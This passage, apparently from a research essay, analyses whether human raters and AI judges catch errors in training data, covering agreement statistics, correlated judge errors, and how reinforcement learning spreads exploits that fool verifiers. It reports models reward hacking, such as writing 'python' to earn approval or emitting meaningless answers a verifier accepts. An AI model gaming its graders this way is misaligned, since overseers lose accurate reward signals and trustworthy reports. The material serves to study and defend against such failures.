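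In its strong form, the argument assumes that a rater has one ability that applies equally to every error type, so that $m_k = m$ for all $k$. The mix of errors then stops mattering:

$$\sum_k p_k m = m \sum_k p_k = m$$

If this were true, 60 familiar bugs would be enough to put a limit on the miss rate for errors nobody has thought of yet.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make essentially this assumption about AI judges. They want to work out what share of a model's answers are right from the share that a judge approves. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that the judge approves, $s$ the share of right answers it approves, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Human-labeled examples supply $s$ and $f$, and the corrected estimate is

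$$\text{share of right answers} = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

This works even if the new answers are right much more or less often than the labeled examples, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style may also affect a judge, but their main analysis leaves out these features, which an exploit can use.

In the programming example, suppose half of the policy's programs are right and raters approve all of those. Suppose also that $f$, measured on the known-answer items, is 10%. If the new kind of wrong program makes up 2% of wrong programs, raters approve 55.8% of all programs, and the formula gives a corrected estimate of 51% right, which is close. If the new kind makes up 75% of wrong programs, raters approve 85% of all programs, and the corrected estimate rises to 83%, although still only half of the programs are right.

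Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether two AI judges had the same error rates on answers from two different models. On engineering questions, one judge approved about 36% of one model's wrong answers and 20% of the other's. In the other seven comparisons, across four subjects, any difference was small enough to be chance. Assuming equal error rates therefore often looked reasonable for wrong answers, but it failed for right answers in biology, where both judges rejected about a quarter of one model's right answers and less than 3% of the other's. The model with more rejected right answers was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with error rates measured on the other model widened the gap to 33 points.

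The result shows that a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers, even though Fiedler hadn't trained either model to please the judge. The judges were AIs, so the result doesn't establish how stable human error rates are.

It is more plausible to claim only that raters who are better at finding known errors also tend to be better at finding new ones. That would justify using the scores to choose raters, but the scores still wouldn't show how many new errors the chosen raters miss. Suppose one rater misses 5% of familiar bugs and 85% of the new kind, while another misses 20% and 95%. The developer should prefer the first rater, but that rater will still approve most programs with the new kind of bug. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* describes a similar problem in AI judges, which can still rank answers correctly after a change of task even though their stated probabilities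 become unusable.

Whether the strong version holds depends on how raters find errors. Some might work out what a program should do and then run it on a wide range of inputs, including very large and strange ones. This method doesn't require knowing the bug in advance, so most of their misses would come from lapses of attention, which could happen with any type of bug. Others might look for a list of familiar faults and try two or three simple inputs, in which case their score measures how well they know the list. A ten-minute limit encourages this approach, and so does feedback on missed items, because it teaches raters the kinds of error that the test contains. Both groups could catch nearly all the familiar bugs, so the developer would need an error type that neither had practiced on to tell them apart.

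## Can agreement among raters expose a mistake they share?

An agreement audit gives several raters the same output and compares their judgments. It needs no answer key, so it could in principle catch a type of error that nobody anticipated when writing the known-answer items. If two raters disagree about whether a program works, the developer learns that one of them is wrong. But if they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong.

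### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Suppose raters A and B judge the same 100 programs:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| A rejects | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 programs, so raw agreement is 80%. Some of this would happen by luck. If A approved 60% of programs at random and B approved 70%, both would approve 42% and both would reject 12%, which adds up to 54%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 46 points the raters achieve:

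$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.57$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled judgments. Here 65% of the pooled judgments are approvals, so chance agreement is 54.5% and alpha is about 0.56. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with skipped items, and with scales such as 1 to 5, where a 4 and a 5 should count as closer than a 1 and a 5. Khan mentions 0.80 as Krippendorff's rule of thumb for reliable data.

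Correcting for chance makes both numbers depend on what the policy produces. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, independently, agree on 82% of programs, however many of the programs are correct. But their kappa is 0.64 if half of the programs are correct and only 0.25 if 95% are. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) discusses this known paradox. In RLHF, kappa can therefore fall simply because the policy has improved.

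Their more basic objection is that two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Two raters who were wrong about every program could have a kappa of 1. Khan's hotline project used hidden answer keys instead of agreement because three people who all mishear a muffled word the same way agree perfectly. Khan thinks statistics could solve the problem with thirty annotators, but that depends on why the annotators are wrong.

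### Five raters and one exploit

Suppose five raters judge a program with a familiar bug, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing it. Any two of them agree if both catch the bug or both miss it:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

The majority is wrong only if at least three miss it:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.1^i \, 0.9^{5-i} \approx 0.009$$

So the majority is wrong in about 1% of cases. Suppose instead that the program contains an exploit that fools each rater with probability 0.9. Any two raters still agree 82% of the time, because the same two terms appear in the sum, but the majority is wrong in about 99% of cases. A single rater would be wrong in 90%, so adding the other four raises the error rate, and a majority of thirty raters would almost never be right.

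The size of the majority doesn't expose the mistake either. For the familiar bug and the exploit alike, the raters are unanimous 59% of the time, split four to one 33% of the time and three to two 8%.

If these raters also approve correct programs 90% of the time, their votes on programs with the exploit follow exactly the same distribution as their votes on correct programs, so no formula that uses only the votes can separate the two. If the policy replaced all its familiar bugs with the exploit, the developer would see the same votes as if the policy had stopped making mistakes.

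### Estimating each rater's reliability

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a more sophisticated way to combine judgments. They were working on patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody has the true one. Their method estimates the doctors' error rates and the true answers together. Applied to programs, it works like this:

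1. Take the majority judgment on each program as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate how often they approve right programs and how often they approve wrong ones. Also estimate what share of programs is right.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each program is right, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

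For step 3, let $\pi$ be the estimated share of right programs, $s_j$ the share of these that rater $j$ approves, and $f_j$ the rater's false-positive rate. If everyone approves a program, the probability that it is right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{\pi \prod_j s_j}{\pi \prod_j s_j + (1-\pi)\prod_j f_j}$$

For a rater who rejects the program, $1-s_j$ and $1-f_j$ replace $s_j$ and $f_j$.

The Dawid–Skene model can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose one category and a third chooses another. Because the majority's category is rare and the third annotator is more accurate, the model gives the third annotator's answer a probability of 89%. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five annotators per item, drawn from a pool of twelve, two of whom were usually wrong. Dawid–Skene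 recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote.

The simulated annotators erred independently, as the method assumes. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the assumption is that once you know an item's true label, one annotator's answer gives no further information about another's. An exploit violates this assumption because a wrong program that annotator A approves is more likely to contain the exploit, so annotator B is more likely to approve it too.

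Suppose five raters judge 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 20 have familiar bugs and 20 contain the exploit. All five raters judge the 80 programs without the exploit perfectly. Raters A to D approve the 20 exploit programs, but rater E tries large inputs and rejects them.

The first guess follows the majority, so it treats the exploit programs as right. By that standard, A to D have made no mistakes, while E has rejected 20 of 80 right programs. Step 3 then combines four approvals from apparently perfect raters with one rejection from a rater who seems too strict, and gives the exploit programs a 100% probability of being right. Repeating the steps changes nothing. E judged all 100 programs correctly but gets an estimated accuracy of 80%, while the other four judged 80 correctly and get 100%. These estimates also reproduce the observed votes exactly, so testing the model's fit to the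 data wouldn't reveal the problem.

Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern in simulations of similar models with three or four observers. When some observers made errors together, the models underestimated those observers' error rates and overestimated the error rates of the independent observers. Torrance-Rynard's *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* reports that this bias is often fairly small, but may be serious when a disease is rare and the tests give many false alarms. The equivalent for raters is a hard task on which few outputs are right and raters approve many of the wrong ones.

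Adding raters doesn't necessarily expose a mistake they share. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that even if every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes their errors are independent can keep getting a constant share of labels wrong as judges are added. A method that uses the correct pattern of dependence becomes almost perfect in the same setting, but the developer doesn't know that pattern for a novel exploit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, needed about 100 trusted labels to choose between ways of combining votes, and none of the methods they tried consistently beat a plain majority vote. Trusted labels are known answers, so they help with a shared error only if they include cases where it occurs.

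### AI judges that make the same mistakes

The best measurements of shared error come from AI models, which developers increasingly use as judges in place of people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the votes of nine frontier models used as judges count for about as much as two independent votes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic verifiers, repeats the figure.

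Kohli gave nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of effective votes from $n$ judges is

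$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/4.128, or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas Kohli expected less than one such pair if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, the best single model on 71.8%, and Dawid–Skene on 70.7%.

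Changing the prompt made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. The nine models were much more accurate (92.7%) when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, a task closer to a rater's job, but their votes still amounted to only two effective votes.

Kohli estimates that ten people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks. This suggests that people share fewer errors than the models do, but the comparison is rough. The study treats the majority human answer as correct, so it can't detect an error that most people make.

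Newer, better models haven't solved the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each chose the better answer 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three models supplied only about 1.4 effective votes. Five smaller open models were far less accurate, but their errors correlated at only 0.20. Using many more judges doesn't seem to help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) again found about two effective votes on this kind of measure, though other measures gave between 2.3 and 6.5.

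A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but did better together than any one alone. Such panels are less useful for catching errors that look convincing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which another type of model had given a wrong answer with high confidence. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

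A low correlation isn't reassuring by itself. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the answer key on up to 20% of 2,000 comparisons, picking ones where a group of judges with a known bias would then be wrong together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent even though their majority had become less reliable. The five-rater example shows the same pattern. If half of the wrong programs contain the exploit, the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.64, and the formula gives 1.4 effective votes. If all the wrong programs contain it, the correlation drops to zero and the formula gives five effective votes, but the majority is wrong 99% of the time.

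### Can raters' explanations help?

If votes aren't enough, a developer might ask raters to explain them, but the explanations may be unreliable. In a study reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked why it was better. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a swap. In 91% of the 200 swaps, people did not object.

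They did not necessarily adopt the swapped answer in all of these cases. Only 21% of the 200 explanations drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% matched the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it or hadn't read the new page closely. A further 35.5% were too vague to match either. AI models did the initial sorting of the explanations. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional rating tools often show both, so raters might notice more swaps there.

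Still, the explanations that people gave without noticing a swap were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. An auditor reading them could therefore find a sensible reason for a judgment the rater never made. The experiment is evidence about how reliable explanations are, but Wu didn't test whether several raters accept the same swap, so it doesn't show how often raters share an error.

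Wu also trained reward models on data with some preferences reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which an audit could easily miss. Reversing the 30% of comparisons that were hardest to judge did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. An average accuracy or agreement score can therefore look acceptable when the errors are concentrated in one kind of comparison.

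### When disagreement is useful

Agreement statistics are good at exposing vague instructions, because even careful raters will often disagree if they interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should then fix the question instead of treating the disagreement as noise or as a difference in values. They recommend checking whether groups of raters answer the same items differently, which can reveal that a team in one country is applying a different standard. Known-answer items can hide this, because whoever writes the answer key has to pick one standard.

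Disagreement can also reveal an exploit that fools only some raters. The five-rater calculation gives the following results as an error becomes harder to spot:

| Chance that a rater misses the error | Any two raters agree | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1% |
| 30% | 58% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

If an exploit becomes more convincing over several rounds of training, agreement on the affected programs first falls and then recovers. So a sudden drop is a good reason to have an expert look at the outputs, but a later recovery doesn't mean the problem has gone away. The drop may also be hard to see. If 5% of programs contain an exploit that fools half of the raters, overall agreement falls only from 82% to about 80%. And if most raters get worse together, as they did in Wen and colleagues' disputed human study, agreement may not fall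 at all.

The developer could look at individual dissenting votes as well as the average. Hossain and colleagues found 319 comparisons on which a majority of their AI judges was wrong. On 104 of them, removing one group of judges that tended to err together produced the right answer, so the other judges' votes contained useful information. Without an answer key, the developer would need an expert to check the dissenting votes. Suppose that half of the programs are right, that raters approve 90% of those, and that 2% of the wrong programs contain the exploit. The expert would have to re-rate about 50 programs that a single rater had rejected to find one with the exploit. Once half of the wrong programs contain the exploit, the expert would need to re-rate only about three.

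This only works if at least one rater dissents, and in the example the five raters unanimously approve 59% of the programs with the exploit. The developer can make dissent more likely by including raters who work differently, such as one who gets an hour per program or one who always tests large inputs. Rater E would be useful here, but a project that drops people for disagreeing too often with the others would probably drop E first.

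## How does training find errors the checks leave out?

The calculations so far treated the mix of errors in the policy's programs as fixed, but training changes it. Training can turn a rare exploit into the policy's most common kind of mistake, even though no step in training searches for exploits.

A policy chooses each word partly at random, so its attempts at one programming problem differ in method, layout and mistakes. Each update makes the features of the high-scoring attempts a little more likely, and over thousands of updates this acts as a search for whatever gets a high score.

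In the programming example, raters reject most programs with one of the four familiar bugs, so training makes those bugs rarer. The policy can avoid them by writing correct programs or by writing programs that are wrong in a way raters overlook. Raters approve both, so the same training that reduces familiar bugs also favors unfamiliar ones.

An exploit can be too rare for people to notice but common enough for training to find. A random sample of 60 wrong programs will probably miss an error that occurs in 1% of them. But if a training run scores 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, an exploit that occurs in 1% of attempts will appear about 640 times.

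### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

How far an exploit spreads depends partly on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

Suppose the policy has several strategies for a problem. A strategy here is just a habitual way of writing an answer and needn't involve a plan. Let $x_i$ be the share of outputs that use strategy $i$ before training, $y_i$ its share afterwards, and $r_i$ its average reward. Training with the penalty tries to maximize

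$$\sum_i y_i r_i - \beta \sum_i y_i \ln\frac{y_i}{x_i}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the shares have moved. At the maximum, shifting a little share from one strategy to another can't improve the total, so $r_i - \beta \ln(y_i/x_i)$ must be the same for every strategy. It follows that

$$y_i \propto x_i \, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

An answer's share of the model's output after training is proportional to its share before training times an exponential of its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives this formula both for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards from automatic checks, and notes that practical algorithms only approximate it. A small $\beta$ means only a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as $\beta$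 approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could already produce.

Suppose the programming problems are hard and the policy has two strategies. One is an honest attempt at the whole problem, which produces a correct program half the time and a program with familiar bugs the other half. The other is the exploit, a program that handles only simple inputs and is always wrong. The exploit makes up 1% of outputs at the start of training. Raters approve every correct program, 10% of programs with familiar bugs and 90% of exploit programs, so they approve 55% of honest attempts.

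With $\beta = 0.07$, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by

$$e^{(0.90-0.55)/0.07} = e^5 \approx 148$$

This raises the odds from 1:99 to about 148:99, or 60% of outputs. With $\beta = 0.35$, it multiplies the odds by only $e$, or about 2.7.

| | Exploit's share of outputs | Programs approved | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 55% | 50% |
| After training, $\beta = 0.35$ | 2.7% | 56% | 49% |
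| After training, $\beta = 0.07$ | 60% | 76% | 20% |

From the first row to the last, approval rises by about 20 percentage points while correctness falls by about 30. The exploit's share of wrong programs rises from 2% to 75%. These are the first and last rows of the earlier table, where the false-positive rate rose from 12% to 70% while the known-answer score stayed at 90%.

Raters who improved only at finding familiar bugs would make this worse. If they caught every familiar bug, they would approve 50% of honest attempts instead of 55%, and the exploit would reach 75% of outputs instead of 60%. They would also give the policy a stronger incentive to learn to write correct programs, a benefit this example leaves out.

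On easier problems, training makes the exploit less common. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, raters approve 95.5% of them, compared with 90% for the exploit. With $\beta = 0.07$, the exploit's share then falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The two approval rates are equal when honest attempts succeed about 89% of the time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Easier coding tasks slowed the spread of an exploit and made it less common. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps didn't change this, so the easier tasks did more than delay the exploit.

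These results assume that the policy can choose a strategy, such as attempting the whole problem, but can't choose whether it succeeds. If the formula applied to individual programs instead, correct ones would gain the most because raters approve all of them, and they would make up more than 99% of outputs after training at $\beta = 0.07$. Actual training falls between these two cases because it also improves the policy's skill. An exploit is most attractive where skill improves slowly and the exploit is easy to repeat across problems.

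Developers can also weaken the penalty without changing $\beta$, by periodically making the current policy the new starting point. The formula applies again from there, so $k$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. For example, five rounds at 0.35 are equivalent to one at 0.07. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this result and finds that it holds in experiments for the reward model's score. But true quality held up significantly better with repeated resets than with a lower $\beta$, so the formula can overstate the damage.

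The formula compares only the start and end of training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what happens in between, for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. They prove that the verifier can accept more outputs overall while a growing share of those it accepts are wrong. These errors influence each update in proportion to their share, so as the share grows, it tends to grow faster. It can still shrink if learning to produce correct outputs makes the errors less likely.

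They also prove that no one can find the errors from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the outputs and the verifier's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Someone has to check the accepted outputs independently of the verifier to find out which are wrong.

### An experiment with planted blind spots

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different kinds of verifier error affect training. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because a program can check these answers perfectly, the researchers could deliberately introduce errors into the verifier and still measure how many answers were correct. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an error-free verifier.

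Some of the errors were random. For example, the verifier approved each wrong answer with a fixed probability, whatever the answer contained. Others were systematic, meaning they depended on some feature of the answer. One verifier approved any answer that contained the word "python", another approved any answer that contained "Certainly", and a third approved wrong numbers that were close to the right one. The models trained for up to 500 steps, then answered each of 500 new questions 16 times.

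| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

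A verifier that approved half of all wrong answers at random did little damage, but one that approved answers containing the word "python" destroyed the models' ability to do the task. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so this verifier's false-positive rate was very low then. It would have looked excellent in a test on the untrained model's answers.

The two trigger words led to different results because the models learned more than the words themselves. The models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. But once the verifier approved nearly everything, training did little to improve them further, so they stopped short of full accuracy. The models rewarded for "python" started writing what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output containing an arbitrary number. Training had reinforced this way of answering even though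 it almost never gave the right result.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For each answer $y$, they calculated $A^*(y)$, which is how far its true reward was above or below the average for the same question, in standard deviations. They then averaged this over the set $S_t$ of answers containing the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

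A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the rest. The researchers repeated the OLMo experiment with about 60 three-word triggers, each of which appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse. With "reason step by", which began in 12.8% of answers, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, and only 2% of its answers were correct. Common triggers with a positive value led to a plateau.

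Rarer triggers with a negative value usually faded. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but began at only 5.9%, and the model reached 89% without using it. The formula doesn't predict this, because a phrase that always earns full reward should have beaten a starting policy that was right only a fifth of the time. The policy probably learned to do the sums first, after which the phrase offered little advantage. This suggests that an exploit has to spread before the policy learns to do the task without it.

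Halving the range of wrong numbers that the verifier accepted could also make the outcome worse. Training reached a plateau when the verifier accepted numbers slightly above or below the right one. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at first, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

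They also tried triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" won approval in 80% of cases, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it at all. The same is true in the worked example, where an exploit that raters approved only half the time would lose to honest attempts, which they approve 55% of the time.

The main results were similar across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But one model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never received the reward for that word. In the formula, a strategy that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

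### Verifiers that did well before training

Real verifiers have blind spots that good results on a fixed set of answers can hide. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains why. A verifier's occasional errors average out when it scores behavior that already exists. But when it supplies the reward for training, training pushes the policy toward the cases the verifier gets wrong, and a single rare blind spot can make the score useless.

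This happened to a verifier that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained to check mathematical answers. They further trained a small language model on sample verifications that had reached the right verdict. This improved the verifier by the usual measures. On a fixed set of difficult answers, the share of right answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

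The researchers then used each version of the verifier to reward a policy, after a set of rules had accepted the answers that clearly matched the key. With the original version, the policy averaged 57.3% on several mathematics benchmarks. With the improved version, its best average was 55.6%, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. After about 450 steps, the reward from the improved verifier jumped, but the scores from GPT-4o, the independent judge, showed no matching improvement. The policy had started giving nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and its real accuracy then fell sharply.

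Greater accuracy didn't always make a verifier easier to exploit. Another verifier, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was more accurate than both versions on the fixed answers, and the policy didn't exploit it. The policy didn't exploit the original version either, but that version approved many meaningless answers when the researchers tested it on them directly. They suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. A training run without exploits is therefore weak evidence of how the same verifier would do with a stronger policy.

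A verifier can also miss a larger share of errors without any search for its weaknesses, because a better model makes less obvious mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

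The weaker model often contradicted itself or made other surface errors. The stronger one more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found the same general pattern in other subjects and with nearly all the verifiers they tried. They compared two different models rather than one model at two stages of training, and neither had trained against this verifier. The result shows how much the mix of errors, $p_k$ in the earlier formula, can matter even before any search for exploits begins.

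Flaws of this kind also get into commercial products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the growing number of goblins mentioned in ChatGPT's answers to a reward intended to encourage its "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the reward tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. This was a quirk of style, not an error of fact, but it's hard to imagine anyone writing a known-answer question about goblins beforehand. Goblins are also easy to notice and count, which probably helped OpenAI find the problem. A habit of writing programs that fail on large inputs would be much harder to spot.

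### When errors do little harm

Policies can still learn when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of automatic verifiers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one of the studies, the verifier reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while a model was learning mathematics. The model's score on a standard test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the errors.

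This works because random approvals favor no particular kind of wrong answer. Suppose a verifier approves a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $h$ of right ones, regardless of what the answers contain. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$(1-h) - f = 1 - f - h$$

As long as right answers earn more on average than wrong ones, being right is still the best way to earn reward, although learning may be slower. With 40% of rewards reversed, the difference in average reward is 0.2. But another model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, and in a different study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

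This suggests that developers can tolerate a fair amount of random carelessness from human raters if they collect enough judgments. Known-answer items are best at finding these careless mistakes. Errors that careful raters make consistently are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to produce whatever causes them.

Even systematic errors don't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied 250 short programming tasks whose tests are known to let some wrong programs through. Each task has about three tests, and a later project added roughly a hundred more. Zhang set out the main comparisons in advance, then trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on either the original tests or the extra ones.

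After 400 steps, the first model was earning 8.37 percentage points more reward on the original tests than its counterpart was on the extra tests. But when Zhang used the extra tests to score both models on new tasks, their scores differed by 0.20 points, and the true gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow for these models, or for two others that Zhang trained for 800 steps. For one of those two, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

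About half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the first model's run had real bugs. The rest failed because the extra tests were faulty or for some other reason. The models already made the same kinds of mistakes before training, so Zhang could sample 16 programs per task beforehand and predict fairly well where the original tests would reward wrong code.

This result is good evidence against the idea that training will exploit any gap in a verifier. It also suggests that an exploit needs a separate strategy that training can make more common. The bugs that the verifier missed were specific to particular tasks and seemed to come from honest attempts. On the task where the problem was most persistent, all 55 buggy programs were different. The policy had no general habit, like writing "python", that would have earned the reward on every task, so there was no such strategy to reinforce. Zhang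 trained without a drift penalty, so the penalty can't explain the result. A larger model or a longer run might still find an exploit that these didn't, and Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale.

The policy may also fail to find an exploit before training ends. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested AI judges with planted biases, such as favoring a polite closing tone. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never found the other two, which rewarded features that were uncommon in answers to that kind of task. The researchers expect that the policy would have found them with much longer training, but they didn't test this.

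How common an exploit is before training doesn't reliably predict when it will become widespread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the outputs used one. Models that used a loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. More attempts per problem made models reach it sooner, as did moving from easy problems to hard ones. A simulation based on a few smaller runs predicted the typical timing to within about 11%. But this method requires a way to detect the loophole, which a developer doesn't have for a new exploit.

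### Would the same happen with human raters?

All of these training experiments used automatic verifiers or AI judges, so applying the results to human raters is an inference. Gupta and Joshi's review mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

People are probably harder to exploit than automated graders. A rule that approves "python" does so every time, but raters differ in skill and method, so an exploit that fools only half of them may not increase the reward, as the 50% trigger showed. People would also reject the meaningless answers that the mathematics verifier accepted, and they can tell the developer when something looks odd.

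But people make systematic errors too. If they habitually test only a few small inputs, a policy can exploit that habit on many different problems. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit in their disputed experiment.

In RLHF, the raters' judgments train a reward model, which then scores the policy's outputs. Suppose raters judge 10,000 programs, 100 of which contain the exploit, and mistakenly approve about 90 of those 100. That may or may not be enough for the reward model to learn to score such programs highly. If it is, the reward model can reward the policy for the exploit millions of times before anyone collects another batch of judgments.

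## Do planted and listed errors prepare raters for unlisted ones?

A planted error is a mistake added to an item on purpose to test the raters who check it. Planted errors measure how well raters find mistakes, and raters learn from the feedback what mistakes look like. If either benefit extends to kinds of error that aren't on the list, known-answer items could offer some protection against a new exploit.

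### Counting bugs by planting more

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed a way to estimate how many bugs a program still contains, now known as error seeding. Someone plants a known number of bugs in the code, and testers then look for bugs without knowing which are which. Suppose they find 80 of 100 planted bugs, along with 40 native ones, which the programmers left in by accident. The method assumes that testers who found 80% of the planted bugs also found 80% of the native ones:

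$$\text{native bugs in all} = 40 \times \frac{100}{80} = 50$$

About 10 native bugs should therefore remain.

This works if native bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If testers find a share $q_{\text{planted}}$ of the planted bugs and a share $q_{\text{native}}$ of the native ones, then

$$\text{estimate} \approx \text{true number} \times \frac{q_{\text{native}}}{q_{\text{planted}}}$$

Suppose the program contains 40 native bugs of familiar kinds and 80 of a new kind, and the testers find 80% of the familiar bugs and 10% of the new ones. They will find 32 + 8 = 40 native bugs, as before, and the estimate will again be 50. But the program contains 120 native bugs, and 80 of them remain.

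Planting 1,000 bugs instead of 100 wouldn't help, because the testers would still find about 80% of them. The eight bugs of the new kind are more useful, if somebody notices that they don't resemble any of the planted ones. Programmatic gold, which reproduces recorded mistakes in bulk, has the same weakness as Mills's method.

### Planted bugs and a model's own

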